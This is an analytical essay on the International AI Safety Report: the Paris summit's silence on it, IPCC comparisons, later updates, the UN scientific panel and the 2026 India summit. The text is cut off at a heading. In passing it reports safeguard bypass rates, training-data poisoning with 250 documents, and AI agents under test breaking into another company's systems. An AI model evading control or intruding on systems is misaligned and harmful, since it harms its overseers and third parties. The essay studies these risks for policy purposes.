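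The United States gave no official reason, and press accounts of its objections to the draft differ. Vance's speech is the best guide to those objections. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection rules, and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He wanted international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) and *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial on the speech from the US government's broadcaster, VOA, both put overregulation first.

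None of these comments is a judgment of the report, which does not recommend any regulation. But Vance thought conferences like the Paris summit tended to be too averse to risk, and a long survey of risks is of little use to someone who believes people already worry too much.

Officially, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration for largely different reasons. Britain wanted the text to say more about security, while the United States objected to the whole regulatory approach it associated with Europe. Neither government publicly asked for the declaration to recognise the report.

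### What the public statements leave out

Leaders give summit speeches for voters, investors and other governments. The Paris speeches are good evidence that leaders wanted to be seen as caring mostly about economic growth. They don't reliably show what officials had advised or what leaders said in private.

The known support for the report came from ministers and officials below the national leaders. Chappaz and Kyle were the ministers responsible for AI in their governments, and the French officials who wrote about scientific consensus in the press kit were working on one of the summit's five tracks. Some of them may well have briefed their leaders on the findings, but a speech about data centres would not show this.

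Vance joked on the morning of 11 February that Macron had asked him over dinner at the Élysée the night before whether he would like to speak, and he had said he was there for the good company and free wine. Alondra Nelson gave a speech at the palace on 10 February, published as *Three Fallacies* (2025), in which she greeted the president, "Mr. Vice President" and other guests. She had been on the panel with Bengio at the Tony Blair Institute's forum that week, so at least one speaker at the Élysée knew about the report.

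Macron and Zhang also met on 10 February. Xinhua reported that they discussed relations between their countries, France's strategic autonomy, and cooperation on peace and global challenges. They presumably discussed AI too, but the only related remark Xinhua reported was Macron's thanks to Xi for sending a representative to the summit.

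## Whether the summit owed the report a response

The Paris summit did not formally respond to the report, and no government publicly explained why. Several critics thought the governments at the summit were obliged to respond. Whether the critics were right depends on what those governments had promised and how full a response the critics had in mind.

### The critics' argument

The case comes mainly from Peter Wildeford, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels. None of them lays it out in full, but together they make four claims:

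1. Governments asked for the report. Wildeford stresses that the UK commissioned it with the support of more than 30 countries, and that France was one of them.
2. They wanted it for this summit. In his commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes scientific consensus on the risks as one of the original ambitions of the summit series, with the interim report in Seoul as a step on the way.
3. It found serious risks. Wildeford lists AI-aided hacking, biological attack and AI that permanently evades human control, and adds that methods for managing such risks were still immature.
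4. The summit should therefore have answered it. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary she wrote with Francesco Tasin for the European Policy Centre, finds it telling that the declaration had no substantial safety commitments although the full report was out.

The first three claims are roughly true, although governments at Bletchley agreed only to support the report.

None of this shows that the summit owed the report a response. Governments often commission studies and then ignore them, which may be foolish but breaks no promise. Wildeford comes closest to explaining why a response was owed. He thinks AI summits exist so that governments can work out together where AI is going and agree on its promise and dangers. Companies can't do this for them, and a single government has little reason to take burdensome precautions if others don't. If that is what the summits are for,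 a summit that ignores the main body of shared evidence fails to serve its purpose.

However, France had openly given its summit a different purpose, and Torchio and Tasin even call the wider agenda commendable. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a host that changes the purpose of a summit series must still take up what the earlier summits left unfinished. France had itself joined in the Bletchley and Seoul texts, so it is hard for France to argue that it had no such obligation.

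The critics also want different things. Torchio and Tasin want commitments on safety. Wildeford wants governments to define when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, build the capacity to detect when a model reaches that point, and plan what to do next. Ó hÉigeartaigh's main complaint is that the hosts pushed safety aside. A sentence of recognition in the declaration would have partly addressed his complaint but met none of Wildeford's requests.

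### What a defender of the summit could answer

Few people have defended the summit on this particular point, and some of the best replies come from people who disliked how it went.

One reply is that the report gave governments nothing to adopt. It makes no policy recommendations, as techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, notes in its summary *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* A joint response would also have limited each government's freedom to draw its own conclusions. This is a good answer to Torchio and Tasin, who wanted commitments, but not to anyone who only wanted governments to take notice of the report. The interim report had no recommendations either, and the ministers in Seoul still noted it.

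Twelve days was also too little time to reach a serious agreement on dangerous models. Officials in dozens of capitals would have had to read the report, settle a national position on questions that divided the experts, and then negotiate a common one. EU governments needed two extensions just to approve the declaration. But governments can note a report without taking a position on its contents, and in Seoul they had done so within five days.

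The size of the summit is a better defence. The UK had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS, while France hosted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder to reach. Most of these countries had never asked for a report on AI safety, so they can hardly owe it a response. Six months before the summit, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries that worried more about missing out on the technology. They had poorer countries in mind, but also China and France.

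This excuses many governments, but not all of them. Of the countries that signed the declaration, 21 had noted the interim report in Seoul. The declaration also included a project that only a few signatories had joined, the public interest platform, which had nine founding countries. techUK describes another, a coalition for sustainable AI that started at the summit with 91 members, only ten of them countries. The governments that cared about the report could similarly have issued a short statement of their own, as ten countries and the EU had done in Seoul.

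Work on safety also continued elsewhere. CSIS describes Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events and reports that many AI companies had kept the safety commitments they made in Seoul. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing international bodies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, surprisingly, makes the best argument for this kind of separation. He thinks steering the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because a meeting that tackled extreme risk, economic growth and inclusion together would confuse the issues and get watered-down results on each. He would rather the countries with the strongest technical expertise worked on security risks directly. He expects the US government to find such a project less threatening, since it wouldn't require broad regulation. If he is right, a paragraph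 on catastrophic risk in the Paris declaration might have been worth very little.

But he was writing about what to do after Paris, not excusing what had happened there. By his account, participants who wanted to present work on security threats had to organise their own events in a hurry.

techUK offers a different kind of defence, perhaps without meaning to. It put the report's publication first in a list of four key developments from the summit. The others were the sustainability coalition, the declaration and a $400 million foundation for public interest AI. If the report was itself one of the summit's results, the summit hardly needed to respond to it. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin is more accurate when it calls the report "pre-reading" for Paris. The UK published it before the summit began and Bengio controlled its contents, so the summit can't take much credit for it. Still,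 the list shows that at least one industry body regarded the report as an important part of the event.

### Objections to the report itself

A bad report would deserve less of an answer. The most thorough criticism comes from Pouget and colleagues, who were writing about the interim version. They considered it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. They also thought that it had several limitations:

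- It covered only general-purpose AI and left out systems that were already having large effects on societies, such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition.
- It dealt only with risks, although many countries cared at least as much about the benefits. Ireland's nominee on the advisory panel had recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative".
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The UK had set the procedures alone and given the chair full control over the text.
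- It relied on published sources. The writers had no way to use secret or company data, or to hear from the public.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the summit's sharpest critics, also helped write the paper, which is the most detailed critique of the report. The paper's 24 authors do not all agree with every point in it.

Bengio and his colleagues explained in the interim report that they covered only general-purpose AI because it had advanced particularly fast. That was sensible for a group with little time, but it doesn't help a minister worried mainly about facial recognition. They printed the Irish complaint about tone, and the full report makes clear that governments have to weigh the benefits of AI too. They could do little about the panel's membership, which the UK had arranged. Pouget and colleagues accept that a new and urgent project had to make such compromises.

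Of these limitations, only the lack of secret and company data makes the findings on biological attack or cyberattack less reliable, and Bengio's group also regarded it as a problem. The narrow membership matters more for the summit because it gives a country outside the original group a fair reason not to endorse the report. France and India do not have that reason, since both had nominees on the panel.

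People in Paris often complained that catastrophic risks are speculative, but they were mostly criticizing the debate in general, not the report. The International AI Safety Report answers this complaint with the evidence dilemma, and it explicitly calls loss of control hypothetical. The complaint has little force against the chapters on biological weapons and hacking, which contain many test results.

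The best-known complaint about the report's length is Fu Ying's joke. Wildeford counts 298 pages, which is a lot to read in twelve days but short for an international assessment. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) puts the UN's latest full climate assessment at around 8,000 pages. Politicians can read a 34-page summary of it instead. The AI report also has an executive summary, but governments never had to agree to it.

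### How governments come to own a climate report

Bengio and the UK government both name the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration for the report. The IPCC is the UN body that assesses climate research, and its 195 member governments formally endorse what its scientists write.

The IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of government endorsement. Governments "accept" the full chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, without going through the wording. They go section by section to "adopt" the synthesis report, which combines the findings of several reports. They "approve" the summaries for policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted them.

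De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how the IPCC's approval process works, partly from her own observation of its meetings. Governments first agree that there should be a report and approve its outline. The scientists write it alone, and governments comment on a draft. Then delegates and authors meet, usually for a week. If a government objects to a sentence in the summary, the authors respond and may suggest another wording. If the objection persists, the delegates concerned try to settle it with the authors in a corner of the room. When many countries disagree, they meet in a separate group co-chaired by one developed and one developing country. Delegates can also delete the sentence or record their disagreement. A text passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

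IPCC authors have some power of their own, because governments can't easily override them without bringing severe criticism on the IPCC. De Pryck describes how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

A government that has been through this procedure will find it awkward to dispute the result elsewhere, because its own delegates could have objected to any line and their silence counted as consent. At a UN summit in 2009, IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri reminded leaders that their own governments had approved the panel's latest report and so had "full ownership" of it. Buck and colleagues write that countries in UN climate talks do not usually question the approved view.

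Governments never approved the AI report, so a leader who ignored it in Paris was not contradicting his own delegates.

However, approval is slow. Pouget and colleagues put the whole IPCC process at five to seven years. That would be far too long for AI, since Bengio had to add his note on o3 less than two months after the writers had finished. They also mention accusations that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

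Governments that control a report can also delay it. In 2026 the IPCC's members were deadlocked over the timetable for their next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. In November the dispute reached COP31, the annual UN climate conference, where several countries wanted the main political statement to mention it, as Al-Monitor reported in *Saudi Arabia defends stance on climate reports amid COP31 fight* (2026). The conference ended without any overall agreement, but Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) attributes this mainly to fossil fuels.

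For reasons like these, Pouget and colleagues did not want governments to approve Bengio's report. They recommended that governments help write a broad, slow UN assessment, while independent scientists control a separate yearly report on advanced AI. In their view, the yearly report should stay easy for governments to disown, because requiring their approval would make it slower and less independent.

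### "Welcome" or "note": the Katowice conference

The 2018 climate conference in Katowice, Poland, is a useful test of how much formal standing helps a report. Carbon Brief's *COP24* (2018) recounts that countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference asked the IPCC for a report on global warming of 1.5 °C. The IPCC published it in October 2018, two months before Katowice, after governments approved its summary at a meeting in South Korea. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*, Saudi Arabia gave way at that meeting only when it risked being the only country to block the text. The United States did not block the summary either, but declared that this was not an endorsement of the science.

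This report therefore had almost every formal advantage that the AI report would lack. Even so, at the end of the first week in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference's technical body "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. A US State Department spokesman said his government was willing to note the report and thank the scientists, but that welcoming it would mean endorsing it. Saudi Arabia complained of gaps in the science. The countries most vulnerable to climate change would not accept "note", so the technical body agreed on no wording and postponed the matter until 2019.

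A week later the full conference reached a compromise, which appears in the *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019) of the UNFCCC, the UN climate treaty under which these conferences take place. The countries thanked the IPCC, welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited each other to use the information in it, but avoided commenting on its findings. Negotiators had also cut a passage summarising the key findings, according to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice*.

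The compromise also put the report on the agenda of the technical body's next meeting, in Bonn in June 2019. There, oil and gas producers led by Saudi Arabia pressed for a text that stressed the report's uncertainties, as Climate Home News describes in *UN report on 1.5C blocked from climate talks*. Poorer countries refused to negotiate about the science. Both sides settled for a five-paragraph text, the UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019). In it, they agreed that the report reflected "the best available science" and that their work on it was complete. Gebru Jember Endalew of Ethiopia, who negotiated for the least developed countries, thought ending the formal talks about the report was a mistake, but preferred that to a text listing doubts about it.

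The dispute over a verb had practical stakes, though it can look absurd, as the title of REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) suggests. According to De Pryck, the four countries resisted because they were afraid that others would use a welcome to call for stricter action. Even the compromise had some practical value, since it got the report discussed at another meeting and gave its supporters an official phrase to quote. But a warmer verb would hardly have changed the negotiations themselves. Ronny Jumeau, a negotiator for the Seychelles, complained during the conference that people were negotiating as if the report had never come out.

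A mention in the Paris declaration would have bound nobody, but it would probably have helped the AI report, because people planning the next summit could have pointed to it. The ministers in Seoul had only "noted" the interim report, the verb that four countries preferred for the climate report in Katowice. The Paris declaration did not mention the full report at all, though even the first Trump administration had been ready to note the climate report.

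Katowice also makes it doubtful that government approval would have kept the AI report from being neglected. Governments had approved the climate report, and it still came close to getting no mention. But small island states, which had fought for the report in 2015, badly wanted it mentioned and kept pressing for this three years later. There is no sign that the UK or any other government fought for a mention of the AI report in Paris, and this lack of support may have mattered more than the way Bengio's group wrote the report.

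### Acknowledging the report and acting on it

Most defenses of the summit are good responses to the criticism that governments failed to act on the report, but weak ones to the criticism that governments failed to acknowledge it.

The governments that met in Seoul owed the report an acknowledgement. They had said they looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit, and people who ask experts for advice by a certain date should at least confirm that it has arrived. A single sentence would have been enough, and even if it was an empty gesture, it would have taken little effort. It could have left out the countries that had never asked for the report.

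France owed the report a little more, because the French AI minister had written in the foreword that it laid the foundation for important discussions at the summit, and France controlled the programme. A discussion would not have required consensus or a negotiated text. An hour of ministers questioning Bengio in the Grand Palais would have honoured the foreword, even if they had ended up disagreeing with him.

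It is much harder to show that the summit had a duty to act. A minister could have read all 298 pages and reasonably decided to wait for clearer evidence. The leaders' statement of intent from Seoul comes closest to a promise to act, but its signatories could use the report to guide their domestic policies whenever they chose.

The ministers did owe the public some account of their work on risk thresholds, with or without the report, because in Seoul they had set their own target of having proposals ready by Paris. Wildeford's demand for thresholds is therefore better justified than his complaint that the summit ignored the report. The report could even have helped the ministers explain the delay, because it treats the question of thresholds as still open.

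## Who has run the report since Paris, and what it covers

The report has continued since the Paris summit, although the summit did not choose a permanent host for it. The UK still hosts most of the secretariat, and Bengio has chaired two short updates and a second edition. He and his colleagues also narrowed the report's subject, partly to leave other topics to a new UN scientific panel, which Bengio now co-chairs.

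### The mandate after January 2025

The countries at Bletchley had agreed to support one report. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues wrote that the project's initial one-year mandate was nearly over. They did not want the project to lose momentum after Paris, and thought the UK might have to keep running it until another organisation was ready to take over.

When the UK government published the full report, it said it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. The government did not name the countries that had agreed or set a deadline for finding a long-term home.

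No later agreement of this kind seems to be public. Bengio was still the chair when the second report came out on 3 February 2026, a month after his announced term had ended. Bengio and colleagues trace the mandate to Bletchley in the introductory pages and mention no renewal. The report therefore rests on a 2023 agreement to support a single publication, which governments have informally extended to a second. This avoided a negotiation, but it also means that one government could end the arrangement by moving nine people to other work.

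The second report lists nine secretariat staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, one more than the first, and five at Mila, up from two. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over as lead writers. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the work on the first report, advised Bengio during a planning phase from February to July 2025.

The institute had changed its name three days after the Paris summit, but it continued its work for the report. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These examples leave out loss of control, which might have worried Bengio's group. But a ministerial statement on the renamed institute, published by the UK Parliament, cites the report for the possibility that not all risks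 will come from people misusing AI.

The report became a little less British in appearance. The UK government withdrew its own publication page and sent readers to a separate website for the report and its updates. Press releases now come from the "Office of the Chair" in Montreal. Not much changed legally, since Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is still Crown property and has a serial number from the same British ministry.

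Governments also kept their seats on the Expert Advisory Panel, with the major exception of the United States. The July 2025 list of Bengio's advisers includes a US Department of Commerce official, but the US is not among the 29 countries on the panel for the second report.

### Two shorter updates

The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained that an annual report could not keep up with the field. When the first report came out, models that reason step by step were new and nobody was sure what they would lead to, but nine months later millions of people used them every day.

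The first update covered what AI could do and how this affected the risks. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. In one study, the share of real software flaws for which leading models could write a working attack in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra precautions because of concerns about dangerous weapons.

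Even this format was too slow for one figure. According to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), leading systems could complete over 60% of a set of real-world software problems, but the figure had passed 70% by the time the update came out. Still, a text a few weeks old is much better than one a year old, especially for an official who must decide about a model that companies are about to release.

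The second update returned to one of the first report's main subjects, the weakness of existing safeguards, with newer evidence. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, and as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could compromise a model. The number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but it was unclear how well the frameworks worked.

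The updates came with no new rule about how often they would appear. Both press releases describe them partly as preparation for the second report, which the writers had timed for the summit in India. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a page last changed in June 2026, still reports only two updates since January 2025. The writers may have needed them mainly to fill the year-long gap between full editions.

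### What the second report left out

The second report covers general-purpose AI, like the first, but only its "emerging risks", which Bengio and his colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, along with the chapters on market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. They added a chapter on risks to human autonomy.

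The report now has eight chapters on individual risks, down from thirteen in the first report. Biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control fill about 22 of the 51 pages on risks, or over two-fifths, up from about a quarter before. The part on managing risks is about as long as the part on the risks.

The second report acknowledges that some "emerging" risks are already causing documented harm, and it still covers scams, fake pornography and job losses. The boundary is also not very sharp, since a criminal may not need the most capable model to fake a voice. The change made catastrophic risk more central to the report, but the report still covers other risks.

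In his foreword, Bengio says the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation" and gives two reasons for it. Uncertainty is especially high at the frontier, so careful analysis is particularly useful there, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN Scientific Panel. The second report also quotes the Bletchley Declaration, which stressed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The report describes the panel as one of the places to address the declaration's broader concerns, such as human rights, fairness and privacy.

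These are sensible reasons for a group of about thirty writers with a year to produce each edition. Governments already had other sources on AI and copyright, while there were few careful international surveys of loss of control. But Bengio was leaving the dropped subjects partly to the UN Scientific Panel, which had not yet met when the second report came out. The new scope also gave some governments less reason to read the report. It no longer had a chapter on AI's energy use, for example, which was one of the French hosts' concerns in Paris.

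The second report also includes more specific scenarios and forecasts, based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. These could make it more useful to governments, because they are easier to plan for than the very wide range of outcomes in the first report.

### The UN Scientific Panel

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states decided to create a scientific panel on AI, and the Paris declaration reaffirmed this. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel has to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and it can add shorter "thematic briefs" when it thinks they are necessary. Like Bengio's group, it synthesises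 existing research and does not tell governments what to do.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two could have the same nationality or employer. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair to be from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

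The United States' representative objected that the selection had not been transparent and said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Philippine news outlet Inquirer reported. So going through the UN did not secure American participation, although the General Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus.

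The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven areas, including health and education, the economy, security and the environment, human rights, and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel's members presented it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and others, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Their next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

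| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Agreement at Bletchley in 2023, UK commission | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Who chooses the scientists | The chair picks the writers; governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers | The secretary-general recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who chose the leader | The UK | The panel's members |
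| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | The UN's office for digital technologies, with other UN agencies |
| Who pays | Apparently mostly the UK, which commissioned it and employs most of the secretariat | Voluntary donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | No |

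The list of donors comes from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They point out that the panel did not publish the amounts, any conditions attached to the money or its members' declarations of interest. They don't claim that donors have captured the panel, but they think the public should not have to take its independence on trust. The resolution does require members to disclose conflicts of interest to the UN. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

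Bengio's report has a similar but simpler problem, since it obviously depends on the British government.

The last row of the table differs from what Pouget and colleagues advised. They wanted governments to help write the UN's assessment, because they thought a purely scientist-led process could dilute the content on risks and still fail to win governments' support.

The UN nonetheless created something much closer to the model they advised against. Governments appoint the members but do not approve the findings. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains how this happened. In the negotiations, he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed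 rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures.

There are now two annual assessments by independent scientists. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. The two assessments also share some staff and advisers. Mila says several members of its community contributed to the UN's preliminary report. In July 2025, Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the advisory panel of Bengio's report.

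The UN panel's subjects overlap with those of Bengio's group more than the second report's foreword suggests. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN's preliminary report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave much less coverage to the inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis resembles the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. If they are right, neither report fully covered subjects such as bias, which Bengio's group had partly left to the UN.

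The panel then chose loss of control for its first thematic brief. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the panel's press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio says that researchers had long warned of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents.

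This is the kind of document that the Key Updates introduced, and it covers the Safety Report's most distinctive subject. The UN published it during the week when world leaders gathered in New York. The Safety Report still has some advantages. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and specialists, companies and civil society groups review the drafts. Oweke notes that the UN's thematic briefs, by contrast, get less scientific scrutiny than the UN's annual reports. But explaining why governments need both the Safety Report and the UN's work is harder in late 2026 than it was in 2024.

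### Where the report could live permanently

The "long-term international home" that the UK mentioned in January 2025 was already under discussion. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues had rated three candidates on competence (having the necessary expertise and resources), independence (freedom from capture by any government or company), robustness (ability to withstand political and commercial disputes), and inclusiveness (support from countries all over the world). They called their ratings initial indications.

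| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network of safety institutes was the natural choice to take over the report, because the British institute already ran the secretariat. The network would have shared the cost among several countries and kept the writers close to people who test advanced models. But China was not a member, and the network had only ten countries and the EU, fewer than had launched the report at Bletchley.

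Pouget and colleagues rated the network as robust because it was small and technical, which made dramatic disagreements seem unlikely. That rating now looks too optimistic. The US government, which chaired the network, lost interest in much of the safety agenda in 2025. In November 2026 the American institute's successor had no head, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). An international report that depended on the network would now be in some difficulty.

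The OECD looked like the safer choice because it has long produced regular technical reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and knows AI policy well. But its 38 members are mostly rich and aligned with the West, it usually needs all of them to agree, and China could hardly join as an equal partner. The OECD has since helped with the second report's forecasts and has a seat on the advisory panel, but it has not taken over the secretariat.

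The International Science Council is a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations from around the world. It would bring fewer political complications than a group of governments. But it often gets funding project by project, and it might find it harder than a government body to get information from AI companies.

Pouget and colleagues did not recommend the UN as the host. They doubted it could match the technical depth of the British institute, and feared that running a political assessment alongside a scientific one would compromise the scientists' independence. But they added that if only one process was possible, a scientific report led by the UN was probably the most viable. That point looks more important now than in 2024, because the UN has built a scientific process but not the political one.

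After Paris, discussion turned mostly to the design of the UN Scientific Panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) proposed working groups that would publish every six months and issue extra reports on urgent topics, with a committee of experts drafting an annual report from their work. A separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, but would not control the text. One organisation would then have had both publications similar to the Key Updates and a review similar to the climate panel's government review. The final resolution kept the annual report and the short briefs but not the council.

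The report may not badly need a new home. Pouget and colleagues mention the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned. It had no international mandate, yet the UN used it because it was good and relevant. But the Stern Review did not have to come out every year, and a yearly report needs someone to pay for it even under governments that may not care about it.

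### Whether Paris caused any of this

Bengio and his colleagues do not attribute any of these changes to the summit. They may have been too polite to do so, since they still needed governments' support, but the dates and earlier plans mostly fit their account.

The decision to continue the report came before the Paris summit. Twelve days before the summit opened, the UK announced that it would keep the secretariat and that Bengio would remain chair. The UK government's February 2024 rules had told the secretariat to explore options for reports beyond 2024 and to review the rules before any further reports. They also called for a review of the advisory panel's membership after every summit, which would explain any changes to the panel in 2025.

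The summit and the institute's new name probably had a common cause, the general loss of enthusiasm for the word "safety" in early 2025. The new name came too soon after the summit to be a considered response to it, since governments rarely rename an organisation in three days, and Kyle's reasons concern the institute's work on security.

It is less clear whether the summit led to the Key Updates. Nobody seems to have announced them before Paris, and the summit could have influenced the decision in the eight months that followed. The team might well have decided to write something shorter after its 298 pages received little attention there. But the problem that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe was already obvious in January 2025, when Bengio had to add his note on o3. The interim and full reports had also come out only eight months apart, so publishing more than once a year wasn't new. Disappointment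 in Paris may have contributed to the decision, but the updates can be explained without it.

Of the changes to the report, the narrower scope is the easiest for a sceptic to connect with Paris. The planning phase began in the month of the summit, and the summit's declaration supported the UN Scientific Panel, whose existence is one of Bengio's two reasons for the change. But governments had decided to create the panel five months earlier, and even before that, Pouget and colleagues had proposed splitting the work between a broad UN assessment and a narrow report on advanced AI. The change also went against the summit's priorities. If the writers had wanted to please the Paris hosts, they would have kept the chapter on the environment and perhaps written more about benefits. They may instead have concluded from Paris that covering more topics had not won them support, but there is no direct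 evidence for this.

The summit's clearest effect on the mandate was to leave the temporary arrangement of January 2025 in place. Ministers and leaders from most of the participating countries were in the same city just after the report came out. They could have started looking for a permanent host, or at least set a date for choosing one, but did neither. They had no obligation to do this in Paris, and the UK's offer to carry on made it less urgent.

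### The position in late 2026

The last clear public statement about who runs the report dates from its second edition. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) names Bengio as chair and places the secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute. There seems to have been no prominent announcement of a new chair, new host or third edition by early December 2026.

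If the writers keep to the same schedule, a third edition would come out in early 2027. By this time in 2025 they had already announced the second report and published both Key Updates, so the lack of similar news this year is a little worrying for the report's supporters. It is weak evidence, though, because a team can plan an edition for months without publicity.

Bengio now also serves on the UN Scientific Panel, where his term runs until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. He would have to finish a third edition of the report at about the same time as the UN's first full annual report, which is due by May 2027. He could do both with enough help, or hand one to someone else.

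The UN Scientific Panel's future isn't guaranteed either. The UN describes it as a standing body, but the founding resolution says the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027. That review would be a natural time for a government to propose merging the two assessments or moving the report to the UN.

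## How governments received the second report in 2026

The second report came out on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before the India AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi. As in Paris, a new edition appeared just before a summit whose host had chosen a theme other than safety. India's theme was "welfare for all, happiness of all", and "Safe and Trusted AI" was the subject of one of the summit's seven working groups, according to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The second report got more attention in New Delhi than the first had in Paris, but governments again left the report out of their declaration, and the United States had declined to back the report.

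The Indian government put its support in writing, as the French government had done a year earlier. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote one of the forewords to the second report, by Bengio and colleagues, and was more specific than Clara Chappaz had been. He called global frameworks for managing AI risk immature and pointed to significant gaps in the evidence. He also mentioned "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises to take certain precautions if its model turns out to have certain dangerous abilities. His British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the report would be "showcased" in India.

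### The session on the report

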